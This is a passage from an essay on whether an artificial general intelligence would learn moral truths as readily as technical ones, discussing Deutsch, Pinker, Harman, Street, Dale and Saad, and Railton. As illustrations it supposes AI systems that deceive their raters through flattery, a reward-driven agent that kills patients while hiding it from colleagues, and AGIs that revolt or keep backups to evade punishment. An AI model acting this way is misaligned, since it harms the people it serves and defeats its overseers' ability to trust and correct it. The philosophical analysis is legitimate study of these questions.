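He rules it out because nobody can tell in advance which ideas a problem will need. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch imagines asking someone in 1900 how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity, but nobody would have expected the answer to involve the uranium atom. If engineers had built a thinking machine to solve the problem and, to be safe, had let it consider only ideas that seemed relevant, it would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that every other route to a solution would also eventually require ideas outside the permitted ones, and that even a series of small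 improvements would reach a dead end.

However, a machine that could not think about ethics might make discoveries in physics for a century before it reached the dead end. It is also unclear why the missing idea would ever be a moral one, since the 1900 machine lacked an idea about atoms. The best candidate for a moral idea that physics needs comes from Deutsch's account of the Enlightenment, when people developed what Popper called traditions of criticism. Science made little progress where people punished dissent, so one could say that physics depended on the moral discovery that dissenters deserve a hearing. But a solitary machine needs that discovery less than a community of physicists does, because it might need only to criticise its own guesses.

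Another objection is that if some ideas were beyond every human mind, people might never notice, just as a cat does not notice that it cannot understand calculus. Deutsch mentions the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks that extraterrestrials might comprehend something as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. The long record of human success in explaining things is weak evidence that no such ideas exist, because it includes only what people have managed to explain.

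People do detect many things they cannot explain, though. In 1900 physicists knew that radioactive substances contained a lot of energy but did not know where it came from. Something inexplicable would escape notice only if it left no puzzling traces.

Deutsch gives Patel a different reply, arguing that anyone can claim that anything is beyond human understanding, just as anyone can claim that a robot with a prepared script replaced Patel a minute ago. A claim that something is impossible needs an explanation of why, like those mathematicians have for propositions that no proof can settle. This is a fair reply to someone who asserts that there is a limit, but it is less effective against someone who says only that nobody knows. Deutsch also accepts that no experiment could refute his view.

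Deutsch could give up the claim that understanding is unlimited without much damage to his moral argument. If human understanding has limits and an AGI has the same ones, the AGI could still learn as much ethics as people can. A mind with different limits from ours would be a more serious problem for him.

### Moral ideas as explanations

Deutsch treats objectives as ideas like any others, which people create, criticise and improve. Medicine shows how this might work. Many doctors used to think they should decide for their patients because they knew more about medicine. But an operation for throat cancer may lengthen a singer's life but destroy her voice, and a doctor cannot work out from medical knowledge which matters more to her. A better idea is that the doctor explains and the patient decides. This doesn't work when a patient arrives unconscious, so doctors need a further idea about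 people who cannot decide for themselves.

Each of these ideas comes with a reason, and the criticisms are of those reasons. A mind that can work out why paper wings would fail could surely follow the discussion. If it could also continue the discussion by itself, it would have most of the abilities that Hills requires for moral understanding.

But the discussion assumes that what patients want matters. Bruno, the AIXI agent that gains reward when patients die, could follow every step and would treat the conclusion as information about doctors. Deutsch would have to say that people can criticise Bruno's starting point too. Whether anything in ethics can test ideas as experiments do in physics is a large question, but the more basic problem is that Bruno cannot change his goal, however good the criticism of it is. Deutsch's fourth premise is that a truly creative mind could not have this limitation.

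### Pinker's question about goals

In the dialogue hosted by Walker, Steven Pinker challenged the fourth premise. Deutsch had predicted that people who forced AGIs to work for them would face a slave revolt. Pinker asked why a computer should care whether it was a slave. Following Hume, he thinks that what a system wants is separate from how well it thinks, so its makers could give it wants that a life of service would satisfy. Deutsch answered that he would not call such a system general, because a creative system cannot be obedient. Pinker replied that a machine might invent a new melody or a new cure without craving freedom in every part of its existence. Deutsch then gave the uranium example. Pinker accepted that the machine would need no constraints on its knowledge, but asked why the same was true of its goals.

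Deutsch said that goals are a matter of morality. Pinker disagreed, because even a thermostat has a goal in the sense that it works to bring the actual temperature to the chosen one. For Deutsch, the thermostat is not creative. A creative system working on electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would have needed values to do so. If it could not change those values, it would have got stuck after exploring everything they allowed.

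This does not answer Pinker's question. Steam and solar energy are both means of generating electricity. A machine could switch between them, and revise its judgments about which research is promising, while its only goal remained more electricity. Deutsch had just mentioned that the knowledge needed to win the Second World War included pure mathematics and crossword-solving, which were useful to codebreakers. The aim of winning stayed the same for years, while people pursued it in ways that few generals would have predicted. Deutsch could say that the codebreakers were free to give up the aim, and that this freedom helped make them creative. Perhaps it did, but the example gives no evidence of it.

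Deutsch's argument is stronger when a goal is vague. "As much electricity as we want" doesn't specify whose wants count, or how much coal smoke or risk of a reactor accident people would accept. Whoever discovers nuclear power has to ask what the electricity was for, and may end up with a different goal. People often give vague instructions, so a creative machine would often have to work out what its goal should be.

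However, designers can also set exact goals. AIXI's goal never changes, yet it can still consider every computable hypothesis. Deutsch could object that a real mind, unlike AIXI, cannot check every hypothesis, so it must use its aims to guide its guesses and improve both together, but that is a conjecture about how creativity works. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, and this applies to his own claim that a creative machine cannot be obedient.

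Deutsch offers some historical evidence for his view that forcing a mind into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. Prehistoric children must have been creative, or they could not have learned language, yet for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone invented anything. He infers that their elders trained them to dread new behaviour, until everyone wanted only to gain rewards and avoid punishments. He therefore expects a failed AGI to stagnate rather than turn the planet into paper clips, like the machine with a pointless fixed goal in Bostrom's well-known example.

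Nobody knows much about how prehistoric parents treated their children. Even if Deutsch is right that the elders suppressed new ideas, a machine with a fixed goal, such as making paper clips, would have no reason to do the same. It would use any new idea that helped it reach that goal.

Even if the fourth premise were true, it would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a mind that can revise its goals can revise them for the worse. This ability might lead Bruno to care about patients, but it might also lead Anna, who gains reward when patients recover, to stop trying to cure them.

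### Equal in principle

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also argues from universality that there can be no superhuman minds, because people are already universal explainers. In his view, a mind could think faster and have more working memory than ours, but no more than that, and humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense".

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, thinks this is silly. If being universal explainers meant that an army of robots could not wipe people out, he says, it would also mean that Magnus Carlsen could not beat him at chess. In a footnote to his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he supposes for the sake of argument that Deutsch is right about the universal reach of human intelligence. Even then, he argues, people have many shortcomings here and now, so robots might be able to exterminate them. He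 considers this an important sense in which people and robots would not be equal.

An anonymous commenter protested that Deutsch had never said that robots could not wipe people out. The commenter has a point, because Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, just as humans are. But he also says that technology can equalise any differences in speed and memory, which leaves open when it will. Carlsen's opponent may be able to become just as good, but he still loses tonight's game. Similarly, an AGI that could in principle learn all of ethics might know very little of it when somebody puts it in charge of a hospital.

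Deutsch holds that shackling an AGI's thinking enslaves it, and the commenter also quoted a writer who says much the same about designing an AGI to be friendly. Häggström replied that, by this reasoning, parents who successfully raise their children to share their values are enslaving them too. Deutsch can reply that a child, unlike a shackled AGI, can question what her parents teach her. An AGI that could question its makers' values would not be a slave in his sense, but its makers could not be sure that it would keep those values.

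### Upbringing and AGI criminals

Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals and enemies of civilisation, as some humans are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that nobody could punish a robot, because it could restore itself from a copy. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, which the AGI would have to share or buy, so copying would be expensive and a fine would hurt. An AGI that keeps a backup to escape the consequences of its crimes is, he says, like a gangster who sends his men to take the blame, and the law already has ways of dealing with gangsters.

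For the rest, Deutsch relies on upbringing and on membership of an open society, where people choose their own aims and do not normally act out of fear of punishment. He told Pinker that giving an AGI the means to join society is the only known way to stop the AGI from becoming immoral. He thinks people are already very good at doing this with children, since at most about one in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He also said that no method is foolproof, and that lawmakers would have to adjust the law, including education law, when people were about to create an AGI.

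At that rate there would be about 80 such people alive today, so he must mean people who threaten civilisation itself, not ordinary murderers. The figure also applies to human children, who have much in common at birth. Deutsch told Naval that babies have inborn behaviours such as smiling, and that how adults treat a baby depends on what they see it do. If this is part of why children turn out well, an AGI without such behaviours might turn out differently in the same family.

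Deutsch would reply that inborn behaviour matters much less than what people create in their own minds. But this makes upbringing less dependable too. In the same conversation, he imagines a documentary about the physicist Michael Faraday that inspires one viewer to become like Faraday, while a million others see it and react differently or not at all. He says the inspired viewer created this effect herself, and the film did not do it to her. Presumably a child who learns kindness from a lesson also creates that effect herself.

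### Evil and lack of knowledge

Deutsch's confidence also comes from a broader optimism. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an exchange with the science journalist John Horgan, he defines optimism as the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", and that people can attain this knowledge by reason and science. Intelligent people who do great evil, such as Hitler, seem hard to reconcile with this view. *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview on Audible, has a chapter on Hitler and the orthogonality thesis.

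Whether the principle covers such people depends on whose knowledge was lacking. Deutsch often seems to mean the knowledge of those who failed to prevent the evil. When Naval asked about children who take dangerous drugs, Deutsch said that preventing this is a matter of knowledge, and that when adults fail to persuade a child, there is a reason they failed. He told Horgan that he worries most about followers of evil ideologies getting hold of weapons of mass destruction, because nobody has a plan for defending against them. On this reading, the principle covers Hitler, because his opponents did not know how to stop him in time. But it then gives no reason to think that Hitler, or an AGI, would have become better by learning more.

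The principle gives such a reason only if it means that evildoers themselves lack knowledge. Hitler lacked some knowledge, because his racial theories were false. Anyone who saw this would have lost one of Hitler's stated reasons for murder. This supports Deutsch up to a point, although people also adopt false theories because they want an excuse.

A doctor who poisons a patient for an inheritance is a harder case, because he may be right about medicine, the law and how much his patient wants to live. Deutsch could say that the doctor lacks moral knowledge. If the doctor insists that he knows the poisoning is wrong and wants the money anyway, Deutsch could reply that he doesn't really know it, or that he lacks some other knowledge, such as how to resist temptation. But if every wrong act proves that the person lacked some knowledge, no act could count against the principle. The principle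 would then give no reason to expect good behaviour from a machine that knew a great deal about everything else.

### Why present AI does not count, and what would

Deutsch does not think any of this applies to existing AI systems. According to the summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI, and progress in one is not progress in the other. A chess engine, for example, has a fixed test of success, which an AGI would not have. When Pinker called a poem by ChatGPT pretty creative, Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. If he is right, a chatbot's answers to moral questions, good or bad, are not evidence for or against his argument.

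Deutsch has agreed to one test that would change his mind. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was speaking in Berlin when Deutsch joined live from Oxford. Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* recounts that Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that he would. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his reason, which is that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, so people show that they are general intelligences by telling their story.

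Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a similar test: whether a model could rediscover relativity from only the evidence Einstein had. The models of June 2026 probably could not, according to *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026).

The new proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are more awkward for Deutsch than poems are. He told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge, like any other knowledge, by conjecture. As an example of creativity, he gave Newton's solution to the brachistochrone problem, which asks for the curve down which a bead slides fastest from one point to another. Johann Bernoulli had set this problem as a challenge to other mathematicians. So if an AI system finds a new proof of a conjecture that mathematicians gave it, Deutsch cannot deny that it was creative just because someone else chose the problem. He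 would have to look at how it found the proof. It might have searched through combinations of known methods until one worked, or it might have seen why earlier attempts failed and thought of something new.

If a system did the second, Deutsch's second premise would imply that it was a person, because a system that can create explanations in mathematics can create them about anything. Making it prove theorems on demand would then be slavery. He could avoid this conclusion by accepting that a system can be creative only in mathematics. But then creativity would have a partial form after all, and a machine that did brilliant original mathematics might still be unable to learn ethics.

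## Whether moral truths can be learned as readily as technical ones

A mind that can learn ethics may still find it much harder than chemistry. How readily anyone learns a subject depends largely on how they discover their mistakes, and a trainee doctor has no laboratory test for her mistakes about consent. The dispute over whether moral truths are as easy to learn as technical ones is mostly about what, if anything, could show a learner that a moral belief is mistaken.

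### How false beliefs can expose bad values

Deutsch (2002), in *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?*, accepts that moral and factual claims are logically independent but thinks that moral and factual explanations are connected. People who hold a moral view usually need the world to be a certain way for the view to make sense, and they can be wrong about the world. Deutsch therefore calls it a non sequitur to conclude, as many people do, from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" that reason has no role in ethics.

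Deutsch's examples come from the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On a videotape of Osama bin Laden at dinner, one of his companions said that Americans had feared during the attacks that a coup was under way. Tens of millions of people believed that the Israeli secret service was responsible for the attacks. These are mistakes of fact, but Deutsch thinks they reflect bad values. He also mentions creationists, who have trouble even understanding what the theory of evolution claims, and Galileo, whose astronomy forced him to question the moral authority of the Church. He guesses that right values generally go with true theories and wrong values with false ones.

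If he is right, one can test a moral view by checking the factual beliefs it depends on. Suppose a doctor never tells patients that they are dying, because she thinks the news makes them die sooner. Researchers can find out whether it does. If it doesn't, she has lost her reason for keeping quiet. A machine could do this research as easily as any other medical research.

But the doctor may keep her rule and find another reason for it, or admit that she just hates those conversations, because the evidence refuted her belief about dying patients, not the rule itself. The link between values and false beliefs is also weaker than Deutsch suggests. He gives no count of cases, and people with good causes believe false things too. A campaigner against whaling may be badly wrong about how many whales are left. Sometimes the false belief is only an excuse for values that came first. Bruno, the AIXI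 agent that earns reward when patients die, has no false beliefs about his hospital to correct.

Deutsch's test gives a learner some feedback on ethics, but only on moral views that depend on a factual error.

### Whether wrongness affects what anyone observes

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that ethics lacks a kind of evidence that every science has. *Ethics and observation* (Harman, 1977) starts with the principle that one should always choose five people alive and one dead over five dead and one alive. If an emergency doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, it seems right to save the five. But the principle also implies that a doctor whose five patients each need a different organ should cut up a healthy man who came in for routine tests, if his organs could save them all. That is surely wrong, so the principle fails.

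A machine could run thousands of tests like this in an afternoon, but the tests compare a principle with people's feelings about imagined cases, not with the world. Physicists can follow up their thought experiments with real ones, and Harman asks whether anyone can do the same in ethics.

A physicist looking into a cloud chamber sees a vapour trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought is evidence of a proton because the best explanation of it includes a proton that caused the trail. If the physicist's training explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would be evidence only about the physicist. Now take someone who turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks that it is wrong. An explanation of this thought has to include the children, the petrol, the cat and the onlooker's moral upbringing, but whether the act really is wrong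 seems to make no difference to it.

If Harman is right, a machine that learns by predicting observations never has to learn which acts are morally wrong, because it can predict an onlooker's outrage at an act from facts about the onlooker.

Nicholas Sturgeon replies that moral facts do explain things. In his example, summarised in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved. Harman could say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did, whether or not they were depraved. Sturgeon answers that having those beliefs and desires made Hitler depraved, so nobody can remove the depravity and keep the rest of the explanation.

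Sturgeon may be right that moral facts help explain behaviour, but this does not help a learner much. A historian who knew all of Hitler's beliefs and desires could predict his actions without the word "depraved". One who knew only some of them might find the word a useful summary, and a machine might learn the concepts of cruelty and honesty because they help it predict what people will do. But it could predict what cruel people do without ever concluding that cruelty is wrong, just as a secret policeman recruiting torturers needs to be good at recognising cruelty but need not object to it.

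### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematics may be a better model for ethics than physics is. People know that 5 + 7 = 12 without ever having seen the number 12. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay published on an online forum, argues from this kind of knowledge to moral knowledge. A machine clever enough to take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there cannot be married bachelors. It would not have learned these truths by observation. If it can find such truths by reasoning, it would be odd if it could not find moral truths as well.

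The essay borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he will suffer like anyone else when Tuesday comes. Most people can see without an experiment that something is wrong with his preference. The essay puts the odds of moral realism at about 85 percent and predicts that a far more intelligent mind would see such things even more clearly.

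This is a reasonable argument that a machine could acquire moral knowledge if realism is true, but a poor argument that it could do so as easily as it learns mathematics, because mathematics is the subject in which mistakes are easiest to catch. A simple program can check a fully written-out proof line by line, so a machine can set itself problems, attempt them and learn whether it succeeded without human help. No such program exists for moral arguments, and one would not settle much, because people who disagree about ethics tend to dispute each other's premises rather than their logic.

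One commenter on the essay compared those premises to Euclid's axioms. It seems obvious that two lines parallel to the same line are parallel to each other, but this is false in some other geometries that are just as consistent as Euclid's. Perhaps a mind that did not start from the premise that suffering matters could work out an equally consistent morality that people would find appalling. A realist can answer that consistency is not the only test, since the man who ignores future Tuesdays is consistent but still unreasonable.

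Physicists can at least measure which geometry fits physical space. Harman makes a similar point about mathematics in general. Scientists rely on mathematics when they explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support it. Harman thinks that nobody needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation, so ethics lacks even this indirect support.

### What different rewards teach

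Children learn a lot about ethics without proofs or experiments. They learn from the people around them that stoves burn and that hitting is unkind, and they seem to use the same general ability to learn both. Some people who debate AI safety infer that machines could do the same. On their view, trainers would reward a machine for medically correct answers and for morally decent ones in cases they can judge. If its medical skill then carries over to cases too hard for them to judge, its decency should carry over too.

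It also helps that judging is often easier than doing. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, mention a program that learned to do a backflip from only about a thousand bits of feedback, given by people who judged which of two attempts looked more like one. The judges did not have to be able to do a backflip themselves.

The usual reply is that almost any long-term reward teaches competence, but very few teach good values. Suppose three hospitals each train a machine to run a ward. One rewards it for short waiting times, another for high patient satisfaction and the last for profit. All three machines need to know which drugs work, how long operations take and how patients react to bad news, so they will learn much the same medicine, but they will treat consent differently. The machine rewarded for short waits will cut explanations short. The one rewarded for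 satisfaction will learn that patients are often satisfied even when hurried, and the one rewarded for profit will learn to take more care over consent with patients who are likely to sue. To teach a machine to respect consent, a hospital would need a reward that rose when patients understood what they were agreeing to, even when neither the patient nor anyone else noticed the difference.

Even if values are not especially complicated, a reward that is nearly right can still teach the wrong thing. If the people who rate a machine's answers sometimes mistake flattery for decency, then "say what the raters like" will fit their ratings better than "be decent", and it is probably no harder to learn. The two policies will produce almost the same answers for a long time, but they will diverge once the machine has learned enough to fool its raters, much as some people behave well until they have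 power over others.

The reply is more convincing about what a machine ends up pursuing than about what it knows. The profit-seeking machine, like Bruno, may know the rules on consent very well. But a machine would not learn from any of the three rewards where the rules themselves are mistaken, because someone would already have to know that in order to reward it.

### A bridge and slavery

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowds. The engineers had not allowed for the way walkers respond to a slight sway. People adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further in the same rhythm. The engineers studied the effect with people walking on the bridge, fitted dampers to absorb the movement, and reopened it in February 2002.

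The bridge swayed regardless of what its designers believed. Anyone on it could feel the sway, and the people who could pay for repairs wanted it to stop. An artificial learner could have had access to nearly all of this evidence. A simulation that left out the walkers' habit would have repeated the designers' mistake, but readings from a few motion sensors on one busy Saturday would have exposed it.

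Slavery took much longer. The historian Robert Fogel, quoted by the Sentience Institute, said that it "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". That is a little too strong. According to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed the historian Christopher Brown, there is evidence that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves attacked it from time to time. But an enduring and successful moral campaign against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) examines what led Britain to abolish the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and, later, slavery itself.

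Conscientious people could fail to see that the slave trade was wrong. John Newton, a slave trader who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious and presumably knew all along that he should treat others as he would wish them to treat him. Yet the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he had no moral scruples about the trade until abolitionists had begun seriously to challenge it, and only then looked back with horror on what he had done.

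The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues from the history of American abolitionism that philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed against biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. In her view, people made progress by correcting those biases and by what she calls experiments in living, in which a society tries a new arrangement and finds out what it is like. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after slavery ended. Freed people contested the terms of their work, and so helped to change what their societies understood by freedom.

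These experiments fit Deutsch's account quite well. Defenders of slavery often claimed that the people they enslaved would not work, or could not look after themselves, if freed. This was a factual claim, and emancipation tested it. But most of the testing came after the law had changed, so it cannot be the main reason for the change.

Slaves ran away and rebelled, so there was always evidence that something was badly wrong. But unlike the people on the bridge, they had no say in fixing it, and those who did have a say often profited from slavery. A plantation could also depend on cruelty for generations and still give its owners what they wanted, whereas a swaying footbridge is no use to its owners.

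The history of abolition poses a difficulty for the view that any intelligent mind can discover moral truths. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, explains the timing of the British movement, which began in the late 1780s, by the American Revolution and its aftermath. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several societies to have started lasting campaigns independently, as Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus. A realist can reply that slave-owners had strong motives to avoid the question, while nobody had such motives to avoid calculus. And once one movement had succeeded across most of the world, there was little left for a second to discover.

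An artificial learner trained in 1700 on everything then in print would have found the Golden Rule, many laws that treated people as property, and very little written by slaves. Because it owned no plantation, it would have lacked the planters' motive for deceiving themselves, and it might have applied the Golden Rule more consistently than they did. But the planters and their friends had written many of the books. If its makers had also rewarded it for answers that its customers liked, slave-owning customers would have trained it to defend slavery. With permission, it could have interviewed thousands of slaves and compared their accounts. It could not have run an experiment in living on its own, because that would have required a whole society to change its laws.

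A learner trained today can read that slavery was wrong. This makes it better informed than John Newton was, but it learned the answer from people who had already corrected the mistake. It is in the same position on moral mistakes that people have not yet noticed as a learner in 1700 was on slavery.

### Judgements shaped by evolution

Evolution may also lead moral judgement astray, as bias from money and power does. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that they should shun or punish those who deliberately harm others. Creatures that made the opposite judgements would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel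 that they ought to kill another man's children.

She thinks people inherited basic tendencies to feel that certain situations call for certain responses, and that these tendencies influence the moral opinions people form on reflection. She does not claim that genes determine anyone's moral opinions. She describes her evolutionary claims as speculative, though she thinks their outlines are fairly secure.

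Street then asks moral realists how natural selection's influence on moral judgement relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If they see no relation, then natural selection has pushed human judgement about as wind and tide push a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat could arrive only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most moral judgements would probably be false.

Realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street objects that there is a simpler explanation. The judgement that we should help those who have helped us leads us to return favours, and returning favours helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The judgement has this effect whether or not it is true, just as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove without any belief about stoves. By contrast, it is hard to explain why beliefs about lions were useful without assuming that they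 were often true, because someone who was wrong about whether there was a lion behind the bush might not live to have children.

Street challenges the idea that careful thought can correct for evolution's influence on moral judgements, arguing that people can criticise a moral judgement only by relying on other moral judgements. If evolution has distorted most of them, the ones people rely on are likely to be distorted too.

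Realists have several answers. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. The forum essay on the orthogonality thesis argues instead that evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they now use for purposes unrelated to reproduction, including working out ethics. Street's point about tools is a good reply, because arguments about ethics, unlike proofs in calculus, rest on moral premises. But evolution may not have contaminated all the tools equally. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone.

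Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers claims such as "pain is usually bad". If this claim is true, evolution pushed people towards a truth by making them dislike pain, even if it did so for reasons unrelated to truth. If it is false, realists who believed it already had a problem that doesn't depend on evolution. Skarsaune concludes that, in either case, Street's dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about how they know anything.

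Another common response, set out in the lecture handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that the argument proves too much. If Street has shown that reasons for action depend on people's attitudes, she has also shown that reasons for belief do, and it is very hard to accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes.

These answers may well save realism. But except for Artiga's, they mostly defend moral judgements people already make and don't offer a new way to find out which are mistaken.

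### A machine that asks where its values came from

Dale and Saad consider what would happen if an AI system thought about arguments like Street's. They compare such arguments to a case in which a person discovers that she believes baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone slipped her a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has any good reason to hold it. An AI system could raise the same doubt about its own values, since it would know that humans had helped to choose them, that those humans were products of evolution and not perfectly rational, and that people often influence each other's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth.

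Keeping the system ignorant of these arguments would probably fail. Their premises are scattered throughout human writing, and a clever system might notice the gap and infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good. Training it to respond well to them is also difficult, because trainers need examples of good responses and the experts disagree about what those are. Dale and Saad add that the experts are often imprecise and reluctant to say what their views imply in practice. Engineers also disagree, but they can usually settle on what load a bridge must carry and then test whether it does.

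Moral questions may have true answers even though people disagree about them. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is entirely physical, and few of them conclude that the question has no answer. But when well-informed people disagree for centuries, it suggests that their methods of correcting mistakes are slow or weak. A machine that reads more and thinks faster might speed up the correction, but it cannot learn the answers by copying the experts, because the experts disagree.

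Dale and Saad want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little. A powerful system that changes its values for the worse might do irreparable damage, whereas one that is slow to improve can be corrected later. They therefore want systems to seek human approval before any high-stakes action. They prefer a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree.

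This advice is sensible, but a system built this way would, by design, revise its values more slowly than its beliefs about physics, so in 1700 it would have been slow to reject slavery.

### What each view of morality implies

If moral realism is true, there are moral truths for a machine to discover even if everybody is wrong about them. The machine can look for inconsistencies, compare principles with judgements about cases, check the facts that moral views rely on, and listen to people who say they are being wronged. These methods help, but a machine must already think that people's complaints matter before it can learn from those complaints that people are being wronged, whereas a bridge designer does not need any particular values to learn from a collapse.

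If moral realism is false, part of ethics may be as easy to learn as anything else about human beings. A machine can predict what people will approve of, compare its predictions with what they say, and correct itself. But many anti-realists hold that what is wrong depends on the attitudes people would have after full reflection, which nobody can observe. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that these attitudes cannot be inferred from behaviour alone either.

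Street thinks that anti-realists escape her dilemma because they hold that moral truth depends on attitudes that evolution helped to shape. Dale and Saad are less sure. Suppose that moral truth for a person is whatever her attitudes would settle into if she knew everything relevant, and that she believes wasting food is always wrong. If evolution has left her with attitudes that would make her drop this belief on reflection, the belief is false by her own standards, and evidence about evolution counts against it.

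The views also differ over whether separate minds would ever agree. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, sets out a range of possibilities, all of which he finds plausible:

| Possibility | What there is to learn | Would different minds agree? |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and advanced minds tend to discover and follow them | Those facts | Mostly, with occasional exceptions |
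| There are such facts, but only part of each mind discovers them and is moved by them | Those facts | In part, since each mind also keeps values of its own |
| There are no such facts, but there is a right way to turn feelings and drives into consistent preferences | The right way to do this | On the method, but not on the result |
| There is no right way, but each person's reflection leads to one settled answer | What a particular person would settle on | Only if they happened to start out alike |
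| A person's reflection can lead to quite different answers, depending on accidents such as the order in which she hears the arguments | What a person values at the moment | No, and one person might not agree with herself |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | Ordinary facts about what people value and do | There is nothing for them to agree on |

Only the first two possibilities give a general reason to expect an artificial mind to arrive at values like a decent person's without being given a suitable starting point. If one of the others is true, a machine could disagree with every human about ethics without having made a mistake, and teaching it more facts might never change its views.

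## People whose moral learning fails while their intelligence does not

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt or empathy. If human brains are universal computers, then the brains of psychopaths are too, and universality is compatible with behaving very badly. But general intelligence is more than universality, and it might normally lead to moral competence. Psychopaths and people with certain brain injuries provide a rough test of this.

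### Railton's hypothesis

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), suggests that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to the ethical features of a situation may have a common basis. If so, it would be hard to remove the ethical ability from a highly general system without damaging its ability to solve problems.

His argument starts with infants, who depend on the people around them and so need to predict what those people will do. An infant predicts badly if she assumes others want what she wants and know what she knows, so she learns to represent their aims and beliefs separately from her own. Ethical judgement needs the same skill, because it requires seeing what matters to other people and telling a deliberate injury from an accident. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful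 or unfair, and give that as their reason.

Learning also depends on trust. A baby who waited for proof that people were reliable before relying on them would never have the experiences that could provide it. She has to trust and cooperate first, and become choosier later. Railton adds that a two-year-old child solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, but children readily work together and share the results. This is how people came to build up knowledge over generations.

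The weak point is the step from representing other people's interests to giving them any weight. Bruno, the AIXI agent, needs an excellent model of his colleagues to get away with killing his patients. Railton accepts that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and do well for years by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one, which is closer to the aim of AI research. A community of cheats would learn little, but a machine can read what cooperative people have already written, and a thousand copies of it could share everything they learn because they have the same goal, whatever that goal is.

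Railton says that sensitivity to ethics "could be a deep feature" of highly intelligent systems, but he does not claim that every such system must be moral, and he calls his evidence from psychological disorders suggestive. He also does not think that a machine would need human feelings. Kiener reports in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022* that Railton was mainly concerned with the partially intelligent systems already in use, not with superintelligence. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even a system with excellent moral understanding might not care about morality.

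Psychopathy is Railton's main example of a disorder that impairs both moral learning and intelligence. He cites research finding that psychopaths have lower general mental ability, pay attention poorly, act on impulse and fail to foresee bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others. On this evidence, the brilliant psychopath of popular fiction is not typical.

### Telling moral rules from other rules

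Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even then. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair used this distinction to test ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. They heard eight stories set in a playground, four about acts that hurt someone and four about breaches of convention. Blair asked whether each act was all right, and whether it would be all right if the teacher had allowed it. The other patients distinguished between the two kinds of act, but the psychopaths did not.

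Psychopaths tended to say that a teacher's permission would not make anything acceptable, even talking in class. This conflicts with the usual explanation, which Levy (2014) describes in *Psychopaths and blame*, that people who do not empathise with victims fail to see suffering as a reason that no authority can override. If that were right, psychopaths would say that hair-pulling is acceptable when the teacher permits it. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed, and those who hoped to leave a secure hospital had good reason to condemn everything.

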